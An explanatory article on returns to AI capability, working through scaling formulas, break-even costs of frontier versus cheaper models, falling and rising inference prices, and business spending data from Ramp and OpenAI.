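# Does more capable AI keep producing more value? Market size, running costs and the case of science

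## What it means for returns to intelligence to be bounded

Returns to intelligence are the extra value people get when an AI model becomes more capable and nothing else changes. Developers spend far more on each new generation of models, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the extra value can keep pace with that spending. Some expect the extra value to level off because most work needs only a good-enough model. Others expect it to keep rising because solving the hardest problems tends to be worth the most.

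Most of the models in this dispute are language models, programs that write text by predicting it one token at a time. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* explains that a token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Computers set these parameters during training by running a vast body of text through the model and correcting the parameters when it predicts the next token badly. Later stages of training use worked problems and people's judgements of the answers. Inference means running the finished model on a task.

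Training and inference both take computing power, or compute. A developer pays for training once per model, while the cost of inference recurs with every use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the best language models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, the cost grows tenfold in a little under two years.

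Customers who build on a model usually pay by the token. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* gives prices for two models in September 2026. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens sent to GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million tokens the model wrote. Astra was a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale. Meta charged $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark, a standard model, which is cheaper and at least one step below the frontier. A question of 3,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000 therefore cost 8 cents on Astra and 0.8 cents on Muse Spark.

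### Four links between computing power and revenue

Money that a developer spends on compute comes back, if it does, through four links:

1. Computing power to capability: more compute lets a model do more.
2. Capability to useful output: people and companies turn what the model can do into finished work.
3. Output to value: the finished work is worth something to whoever uses it.
4. Value to the developer's revenue: the developer collects part of that worth in fees.

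Gains at one link can level off while those at the others continue. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an example from an experiment that gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, each randomly assigned one of 13 models or none. On analytical tasks, the grade of the models' unaided answers rose by 0.51 points out of seven for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. But people working with a model improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse, so they averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had.

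So capability rose with compute, but useful output did not. The result probably overstates the problem for 2026, since the participants used a plain chat window on tasks of under an hour, and a firm can let a strong model answer without a human. But the gap also appears in work done by AI inside the laboratories. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) finds that the tasks models complete at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark trends would predict, and that this gap is widening.

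Gains in capability from added compute show no sign of stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the AI developer Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is a rate per month, and the developers were also adding compute and using AI to do research, so it does not give the gain per unit of compute.

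Much of the argument over "diminishing returns" comes from people addressing different questions. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, is talking about capability when he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where past some point there is hardly anything left to improve. Colin Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, accepts that models may well keep improving but doubts that the improvement will be worth its price. He compares this to supersonic airliners, which would halve the time of an Atlantic crossing at a cost hardly anyone wants to pay. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* is about who gets the money. It forecasts that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will create more total value than the leading closed models, but that many companies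 will share the proceeds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, uses the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" to discuss which other inputs run short once intelligence is plentiful.

Someone could accept any one of these positions and reject the rest.

### Altman's three observations

*Three Observations*, a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), is the boldest statement of the optimistic case. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential. He concluded that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

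If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds as much intelligence as going from 10 to 100. This fits the evidence fairly well. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that a capability index built from many benchmarks rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The price claim has also held up and was, if anything, cautious. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the price falls 13-fold each year.

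For the claim about value Altman offers no figures. Its consequences are easy to work out, however. Let C be compute, and suppose that

capability = a · log(C)

where the constant a fixes how much capability each multiplication of compute buys. Suppose also that value is exponential in capability, with a constant k for how steeply it climbs:

value = exp(k · capability)

Putting the first line into the second gives

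value = exp(ak · log(C)) = C^(ak)

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, so value grows as compute raised to the power ak. Ten times the compute yields about 3.2 times the value if ak is 0.5, and about 16 times if ak is 1.2.

Value has no ceiling in either case, but the amount worth investing differs greatly. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on compute yields $10 billion of value. With ak = 0.5, spending $10 billion yields about $32 billion, and spending $100 billion yields $100 billion, which leaves no surplus. The surplus is largest at $25 billion of spending, which yields $50 billion. With ak = 1.2, spending $100 billion yields about $2.5 trillion, and the surplus keeps growing with spending as long as the formula holds.

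The best stopping point rises as compute gets cheaper. If the price halves, the stopping point with ak = 0.5 moves from 25 units to 100, and the bill rises from $25 billion to $50 billion. Spending can therefore keep growing for years even if each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. Altman's conclusion about investment does not need a super-exponential relation, or even an exponent above 1, as long as compute keeps getting cheaper.

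A truly super-exponential relation would be much stronger. Suppose value followed the exponential of the square of capability. The exponent on compute, C, would then grow with log(C), and value would eventually outgrow every power of compute. If the first tenfold increase in compute multiplied value by 1.8, a hundredfold increase would multiply it by 10, the same as a power of 0.5. After four tenfold increases, value would have grown by a factor of 10,000, compared with 63,000 for a power of 1.2. After five, it would have grown by a factor of 1.8 million, compared with 1 million for the same power. Such a curve would be hard to distinguish from a modest power law with data covering only one or two tenfold increases, which is one reason to treat "super-exponential" as a conjecture.

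There are few direct measurements of the exponent, and they are far lower. Merali's earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) found in an experiment that translators' earnings per minute rose by 16.1% for each tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.065. In the 2025 experiment, a tenfold increase cut the time per task by about 6%, which corresponds to an exponent of under 0.03, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero (p ≈ 0.31).

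Both experiments held the tasks fixed and kept a person in the loop, so they could not measure work that nobody would have given to an earlier model. If returns do keep rising, most of the rise should come from such work. These numbers are therefore not estimates of ak for the whole economy, but they do make it hard to believe that ordinary office work, done in the usual way, could have an exponent anywhere near 1.

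### Intelligence has no natural unit

Altman's phrase "linear increase" is also a problem because it implies equal steps, which require a unit. Intelligence, unlike length, doesn't have one. Researchers measure it on several scales, which often rank models in the same order but put very different distances between them.

One scale is log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for its successor, GPT-4. Another scale is the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's measurements, in which GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds and GPT-4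 tasks of about 4 minutes. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is therefore an 8% improvement in log-perplexity and an eightfold improvement in task length.

Perplexity and task length diverge further in later models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored little better than GPT-4 on perplexity. Yet its task length was about 6 hours, some 90 times GPT-4's. This is partly because perplexity covers only the first stage of training, while most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages and from models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks and that nobody knows its lowest achievable value, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Task length estimates can also be imprecise. For Claude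 Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66.

The same data can correctly be described as showing exponential or diminishing returns to intelligence, depending on how intelligence is measured. Suppose ak = 0.5. If intelligence is defined as the logarithm of compute, value rises exponentially with intelligence. Defining intelligence as compute itself gives diminishing returns, because value then rises with the square root of intelligence.

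The constants a and k have the same weakness, since halving the unit of capability doubles a and halves k. Only their product, ak, stays the same when the unit changes, because it relates the resources that go in to the value that comes out, and people can measure both without defining intelligence. Strictly speaking, claims about returns to intelligence are testable only when they are stated in terms of those two quantities.

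### Diminishing returns and bounded returns

Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. They are bounded when total output can never pass some ceiling, however much input is added. Returns can diminish without being bounded, as with a logarithm, which keeps flattening but has no ceiling. The table compares three curves that all start at 1 and show diminishing returns to compute.

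| Compute | Logarithm: 1 + log₁₀(C) | Square root: C^0.5 | Ceiling at 4: 4 − 3·C^(−0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 32 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 3.95 |

For increases in compute of up to a hundredfold, the curve with a ceiling is higher than the logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling. Early results are therefore a poor guide to whether a ceiling exists. The lack of a ceiling also doesn't help an investor much by itself, because going from 4 to 7 on the logarithmic curve takes a thousand times as much compute.

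Researchers who study scaling have long assumed some flattening. The note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* suggests reserving that phrase for results worse than the known scaling laws predict, which would prevent a fair amount of confusion.

Whether a ceiling exists can also depend on what the buyer wants. Fogelson and colleagues, at MIT, imagine two software engineers. One gives a coding model short jobs, checks each result and wants the success rate to rise. The other wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish with tolerable reliability. If a model fails on 1% of the steps in a job, and any failure spoils the whole job, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Halving the failure rate raises success to 95%, and halving it again raises it to 97.5%. The first engineer's gains shrink towards zero, because no success rate can exceed 100%. But the longest job with an even chance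 of success grows from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277, doubling each time with no apparent limit.

Both engineers got the same improvement. METR (2026) makes the related point that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. This is probably because a person must still check the work at 95% but can stop checking somewhere above that.

The second engineer's gains are unbounded, but they take a great deal of compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute. If halving the error doubles the length of job a model can complete, and value is proportional to that length, then value grows only as compute to the power of about 0.15. The calculation leaves out better algorithms and models that catch their own mistakes, both of which help in practice. Even so,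 it is a reason not to assume that unbounded gains are lucrative.

A ceiling also affects the lead that a developer gains by spending heavily. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed and who benefits only from better chips and algorithms. They prove that on any measure with a ceiling, the gap between the two eventually closes. Without a ceiling, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(C)), which itself grows very slowly. With base-10 logarithms, raising C from 10^10 to 10^100 moves that function only from 1 to 2. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, so a stronger program has no extra value for beating people. In a contest between programs, the stronger one still tends to win, and where the winner takes the whole prize, a very small lead can be worth a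 great deal.

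## When a better model is worth its running cost

How much a small lead in capability is worth depends on what the customer would gain from a correct result. Suppose a customer can give a task to a frontier model or to a standard model. Let V be the value of success, p_F and p_S the two models' chances of succeeding, and c_F and c_S the cost of running each of them on the task. On average the customer ends up with p_F · V − c_F from the frontier model and p_S · V − c_S from the standard one. The frontier model is the better buy if

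(p_F − p_S) · V > c_F − c_S

Dividing both sides by the gap in success rates gives the break-even value, above which the task justifies the dearer model:

V* = (c_F − c_S) / (p_F − p_S)

*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives September 2026 costs from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models on a set of benchmarks and combines the scores into an Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that led the index, cost $3.69 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, cost about $1.05, based on the article's ratios. If Fable succeeds five percentage points more often, the extra $2.64 per task is worth paying when a success is worth more than about $53 ($2.64 / 0.05).

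The five-point gap in success rate is an assumption. It matches the difference between the two models' index scores, 66 and 61, but the index is not a pure success rate, and the gap on a customer's own tasks may be larger or smaller. The break-even value would be $264 with a one-point gap and $13 with a 20-point gap.

The formula uses the difference between the two costs, so quoting their ratio instead can mislead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that on strategy and operations work Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task, over 100 times the $0.03 of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, and led by 12 points. If those are percentage points of success, the extra $3.45 is worth paying on any task worth more than about $29. Most work a firm would give a strategy analyst is worth more than that.

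If a wrong result causes a loss of its own, such as a lawsuit over a faulty contract clause, the customer should add that loss to the value V. If a person would take over whenever the model fails, V is at most what that person costs, because success saves the customer no more than that. At $100 an hour, a $53 task is about half an hour of someone's work. A five-point lead at September's prices was therefore worth buying for jobs of ordinary length, provided the lead applied to those jobs.

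Real customers choose among many models, so the relevant comparison is with the next best one. The table shows four models from the Tom's Hardware article, with each index point treated as one percentage point of success.

| Model, September 2026 | Index score | Cost per task | Break-even value against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | $0.05 | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57 | $0.09 | $0.80 |
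| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | $0.55 | $11.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $3.69 | $62.80 |

Fable scores 14 points higher than Luna and costs $3.64 more per task, so it is better value on tasks worth more than $26. On a $30 task, however, Muse Spark is better value than either. Muse Spark also matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score at about half the cost, so in September a task had to be worth closer to $63 than $53 to justify using Fable.

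The break-even value of a task has since risen. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a harder index, on which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task. In November, on a slightly revised version, Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 65, and cost $26.54 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Paying $25.27 more for ten extra points breaks even when a task is worth about $250, or two and a half hours of work at $100 an hour. The new tasks are harder and presumably worth more, so this is not a fourfold price rise for the same work. Fable 5.2 also averaged 44 minutes a task, against a median of 13 for comparable models, which matters if somebody is waiting.

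### Retries and tasks beyond the cheaper model

All of this assumes a single attempt. A customer who can check results cheaply can simply run the model again after a failure. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost of one success is

cost-of-pass = c / p

Erol and colleagues (2025) named this measure, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with theirs. Suppose Fable 5.1 succeeds 80% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 75%. Fable then costs $4.61 per success and Sol $1.40. With repeated attempts, both models eventually succeed, so Sol is the better choice however much the task is worth.

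Checking is rarely free, though. If each check costs h, a success costs (c + h)/p, and the more reliable model needs fewer checks. In this example, Fable becomes the cheaper choice once a check costs more than about $39, or 23 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Retries therefore help cheap models much more in programming, where automatic tests can catch many errors, than in law or strategy, where somebody has to read the result.

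Retrying also works only if failures are random. A model with a 75% success rate might have a 75% chance on every task, or it might always complete three quarters of the tasks and never complete the rest. Artificial Analysis found much of the second pattern on a set of 70 research-level physics questions, where seven frontier models each solved the same 30 questions in all five attempts. If the models had an 80% chance on every question, all 35 attempts would succeed on only about one question in 2,500.

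If the standard model can never do a task, p_S is zero and retrying doesn't help. The only alternative to the frontier model is then a person, and the frontier model is worth using whenever p_F · V exceeds c_F. If it succeeds one time in twenty and each attempt costs $3.69, that means any task worth more than $74. The customer gains the full value of each success, rather than only the value of a five-point increase in success rate.

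On a benchmark of 70 scientific research tasks, Artificial Analysis measured a 63% success rate for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model available at the time. Astra cost an average of $6.24 a task across Artificial Analysis's whole index. If it cost the same on the science tasks and the DeepSeek model cost nothing, Astra's 50-point advantage would be worth paying for when a successful result was worth more than about $12.50.

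Customers seldom know in advance which tasks the cheaper model can't solve. If checking answers costs little, they can try the cheaper model first and pass only its failures to the better one. Suppose Sol always solves the same 75% of tasks, and Fable solves those plus another 5%. Using Fable alone costs $3.69 a task. Using Sol first, then Fable for the remaining quarter, costs an average of $1.97 a task and solves the same 80%. The amount a solved task must be worth to justify using Fable falls from $53 to $18, because the customer pays for Fable on only a quarter of tasks. More kinds of task then justify the frontier model, but its developer sells much less use of it on each kind.

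### A few tasks may carry most of the value

In a February 2026 podcast interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave two examples of how widely the value of a model's answer can vary. If a model tells someone with a broken Mac to restart it, he said, those tokens are worth perhaps a dollar or a few cents. If it tells a drug company to move an aromatic ring, a stable loop of atoms, from one end of a molecule to the other, the tokens could be worth tens of millions of dollars. At Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a 40-word answer costs about a quarter of a cent in either case, excluding any reasoning before it. Amodei expects some developers to charge for results rather than tokens.

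A customer whose computer needs restarting gains nothing from a better model, because practically any model can suggest that. The success rates are the same, so a higher running cost isn't justified, however much the fix is worth. For a company seeking a suggestion worth $20 million, a model that raises the chance of finding it by one in 100,000 is worth $200 more per attempt. The company must still find out whether the suggestion works, which costs far more than the tokens.

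Amodei also said that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer much, but that this doesn't mean today's models are good enough for the whole economy. Both claims serve the interests of his company, which sells mostly to businesses. The formula also predicts both if consumers mostly ask questions that standard models already answer.

Total demand for frontier models depends on how many tasks lie above the break-even value and how far above it they lie. Suppose the average task is worth $3. If task values follow an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become very rare, fewer than one task in 40 million is worth more than $53. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values stay fairly common. The share of tasks worth more than V is then

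(V_min / V)^α

where V_min is the smallest value and α fixes how fast the tail thins out. Those tasks carry a share (V_min / V)^(α − 1) of all the value. The table applies the September break-even value of $53 to a billion tasks, with V_min at $1 in both Pareto cases.

| Distribution of task values | Average task | Tasks worth over $53 | Their share of all value | Worth of five extra points on them | Extra running cost |
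|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $3 | about 20 | under 0.0001% | about $60 | about $60 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $3 | 2.6 million | 14% | $21 million | $7 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $11 | 13 million | 67% | $370 million | $34 million |

With a heavy tail, the frontier model also remains worth using for much of the total value when its running cost rises. If the break-even value doubles to $106, the tasks above it still account for 63% of all value when α is 1.1.

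Good measurements of α for the work people might give to AI don't seem to exist, and we can't infer it from token counts. Tom's Hardware reports that cheap models handled the most tokens in September 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. But that is consistent with every row of the table, since even in the last row 99% of tasks fall below the line.

The table assumes the same five-point gap for every task. If the most valuable tasks are also the hardest, the gap on them could be 50 points, and five points would be a large underestimate. But some valuable tasks are easy. Reading the decimal point correctly in a billion-dollar contract is worth a great deal, and a cheaper model can do it. The case for high returns to intelligence therefore depends on there being valuable tasks that cheaper models fail.

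### A fixed level of performance gets cheaper

The costs in these formulas change quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. This is the 13-fold yearly fall that Tabarrok reported. The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, it uses the cheapest available combination of model and reasoning setting. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

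*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

That is about 80-fold a year, well above the average. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. A customer buying last year's frontier performance therefore saves much more than one buying older performance.

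The 13-fold figure probably overstates the saving on real work. Epoch AI's researchers warn that developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times. Nils Lehr, a reader of the Roodman and Bye post, objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than the cost of providing the service. The model's fee is also only part of the cost of a finished job. If a job needs $5 of checking and the fee falls 13-fold, from $3.69 to $0.28, the total cost falls from $8.69 to $5.28. That is a saving of 39%, compared with 92% on the fee alone.

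*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices than the Epoch AI study did. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and found that the list price per token for a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu's estimate covers the whole range of models on sale, while the Epoch AI study follows the cheapest model that is capable enough. Zhu's estimate also leaves out any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

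Zhu's data could not show whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest for some level of performance, and Zhu accepts that they cannot test Epoch AI's estimate. A more useful finding for customers is that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came with new models, so a customer who stays with an old one gets very little of it.

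### Record performance gets dearer

*The Price of Progress* reports that the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose about 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated these costs by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (which tests software repair) and a set of competition mathematics problems.

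Neither range is precise. The sample includes only five to seven record-setting models on each benchmark. Even for a fixed score, the 90% interval for the yearly price change on SWE-bench Verified runs from a rise of nearly half to a 32-fold fall. The direction of both trends is much easier to believe than their exact speed.

The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance can fall while the cost of running the best model rises, because each new record is set at a higher level. For example, any fixed level might get ten times cheaper each year, while each new record costs three times as much as the previous one did when it was new.

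| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A, the record in year 0 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Level B, the record in year 1 | – | $3 | $0.30 |
| Level C, the record in year 2 | – | – | $9 |

Costs fall along every row, but the cost of the newest record rises from $1 to $3 to $9. At any one date, the top level costs 30 times as much as the level just below it. In general, this ratio is the factor by which the cost of a fixed level falls each year, multiplied by the factor by which the cost of the record rises each year. The ranges from Gundlach and colleagues therefore imply a ratio between 15 and 180.

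Much of this steep last step comes from longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the customer pays for those tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a chart that OpenAI published with o1, an early reasoning model. Raising the model's score on a mathematics contest from around 20% to around 80% took 100 times as much computing per answer, enough to turn a one-cent answer into a one-dollar answer. Each tenfold increase in computing added about 30 percentage points.

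AI agents work through a job in many steps, running programs and looking at the results. This adds a second source of cost, because at each step the model has to read everything that has happened so far. If each step adds k tokens, a job of n steps involves reading about k · n²/2 tokens, so doubling the steps quadruples the reading. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 100 read for each one written. Anthropic reduces this cost by charging 98% less for text that the model has already processed.

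A new model can cost more per task even if its list prices stay the same, because it may use more tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that Sonnet 5 kept its predecessor's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but the cost per task rose from about $1.20 to $2.29. Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more tokens per task and took about three times as many steps on tests of office work. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026).

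In the newest and starkest example, Anthropic cut its prices from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The average cost of an index task still doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54, although a revision of the index between the two tests may account for some of the rise.

Customers can often choose how much reasoning to buy. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at low effort, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. The extra 23 points cost $9.06 a task, so they break even if a successful task is worth about $39. But more reasoning doesn't always improve results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a programming test in which Opus 5 scored 89.8% at its "high" setting and 88.4% at the more expensive "max" setting. The testers found that the top settings tended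 to produce more complicated programs with more errors.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the progress on benchmarks came with higher spending per question. Models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond when cost was held fixed. The difference was much smaller on mathematics and software repair, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than scores adjusted for cost. Customers on a fixed budget would therefore have got most of the progress on those two benchmarks.

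### What long agent tasks cost

The philosopher Toby Ord has examined how the cost of running models on METR's tasks changed as the models managed longer ones. A useful measure is the hourly cost, which is the cost of a run divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. It stays the same if the cost of a run grows in proportion to the task's length. If the cost grows with the square of the length, as the cost of reading does in a long agent job, a task twice as long costs twice as much per hour.

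Ord expects running costs to remain a burden. Ord thinks reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, helps mainly by teaching it to use longer outputs well, and longer outputs make every use more expensive. Ord also estimated that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing per answer.

Epoch AI replied that every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best available when its developer released it. Such a sample can show that setting a new record is getting more expensive, but it can't show that reaching a fixed level of performance is getting cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost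 was still only about a third as much. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold estimate because Ord had to read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on their axes.

Epoch AI says the fall in running costs could slow. Much of it comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and models below some size may be unable to do long jobs at all. These are good reasons to expect the cost of agent work to fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

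Ord's description fits the newest models better than Epoch AI's does. But how much the running cost matters depends on what a person would cost for the same work, a point Epoch AI credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The average Fable 5.2 task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54, or about $36 an hour. A person paid $100 an hour earns $26.54 in about 16 minutes. The model still fails on many of these tasks, but its running cost alone would rarely deter a firm that was about to pay someone for a day's work.

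That could change if the cost per task of record performance keeps rising. If it triples every year, a task that costs $26.54 now would cost $240 in two years, still much less than the $800 cost of a day of skilled labour. At 18-fold a year, it would cost $8,600. The available estimates don't rule out either rate, and the faster one would limit the best models to work worth many thousands of dollars.

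Customers can also wait for the price to fall. Epoch AI imagines that rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Paying at once makes sense only if a year's delay would cost the customer more than the $45,000 it would save. That may well be true for a drug company racing a rival to a patent, but it probably isn't for a library with a valuable archive to catalogue.

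## What businesses have bought

A firm that followed the break-even rule would use the most expensive model only for its most valuable work and cheaper models for the rest. Payment records give some idea of whether firms do this. The most widely quoted records come from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and helps tens of thousands of businesses track their spending, including payments to AI developers.

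Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in the month after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on sale, it made up only 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its dollars. These shares imply that a Fable token cost firms about twice as much as a token from Anthropic's other models, while a Sol token cost slightly less than one from OpenAI's other models. Firms bought a much larger share of their tokens from the flagship that carried no premium.

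Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable 5 had revealed a new upper limit on what businesses will spend on AI. Kharazian argued that developers could sell more expensive models only if they clearly beat Fable 5 and kept competitors from coming close.

One month of data at one price is limited evidence for that conclusion. The 6% share of tokens shows how much firms wanted at that price, but finding the most they would pay requires data from several prices. A small share would also follow from the break-even rule if only a few tasks justify the most expensive model. Fable 5 still brought in about 75% as much money as Sol. The firms in this sample use a Ramp product that tracks tokens, and they lean towards technology, so Kharazian expects that uptake was even lower elsewhere.

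The frontier share of tokens then fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp counts Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol as frontier models, and later added Astra. Businesses told Ramp they were making standard models the company-wide default, which they considered good enough and better value. The frontier share was still higher than at the start of July.

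Frontier models account for a much larger share of dollars than of tokens. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) puts their share of dollars at 67.7% in September and 69.5% in October. If they had 45% of tokens and 67.7% of dollars, a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. Firms had moved a good deal of routine work to standard models but still spent most of their money on frontier models.

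Kharazian now describes the market differently. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, the economist rejects the idea that firms have decided they don't need a Ferrari to go to the grocery store: "People are still buying the Ferrari", which is getting very cheap. This account fits the October figures better than an upper bound does. Anthropic's growth also supports this account, since the company sells some of the most expensive models. The share of firms on Ramp that pay Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Many of those firms may be buying Anthropic's cheaper models, though.

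### Requests to OpenAI's frontier models

In December 2026, OpenAI published *The demand for frontier intelligence*, by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar. It covers April 20 to November 22, when the company launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Per active business user, weekly requests to frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold and requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, so the frontier share of requests grew 2.5-fold. OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, so it could have risen from 4% to 10% or from 30% to 75%.

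The sample consists of people using ChatGPT Business, a self-service plan, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which firms buy by contract (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months*, 2026). People on such plans usually see no price for each request, so they have less reason to economise than a firm that pays by the token. Chris Talevi, head of security at Domino Data Lab, told IT Brew that people tend to use whichever model is the default, often the best one, and that a surprising number write emails with Fable or Astra. A rise in requests is good evidence that people use frontier models more, but weaker evidence that they would pay more for them.

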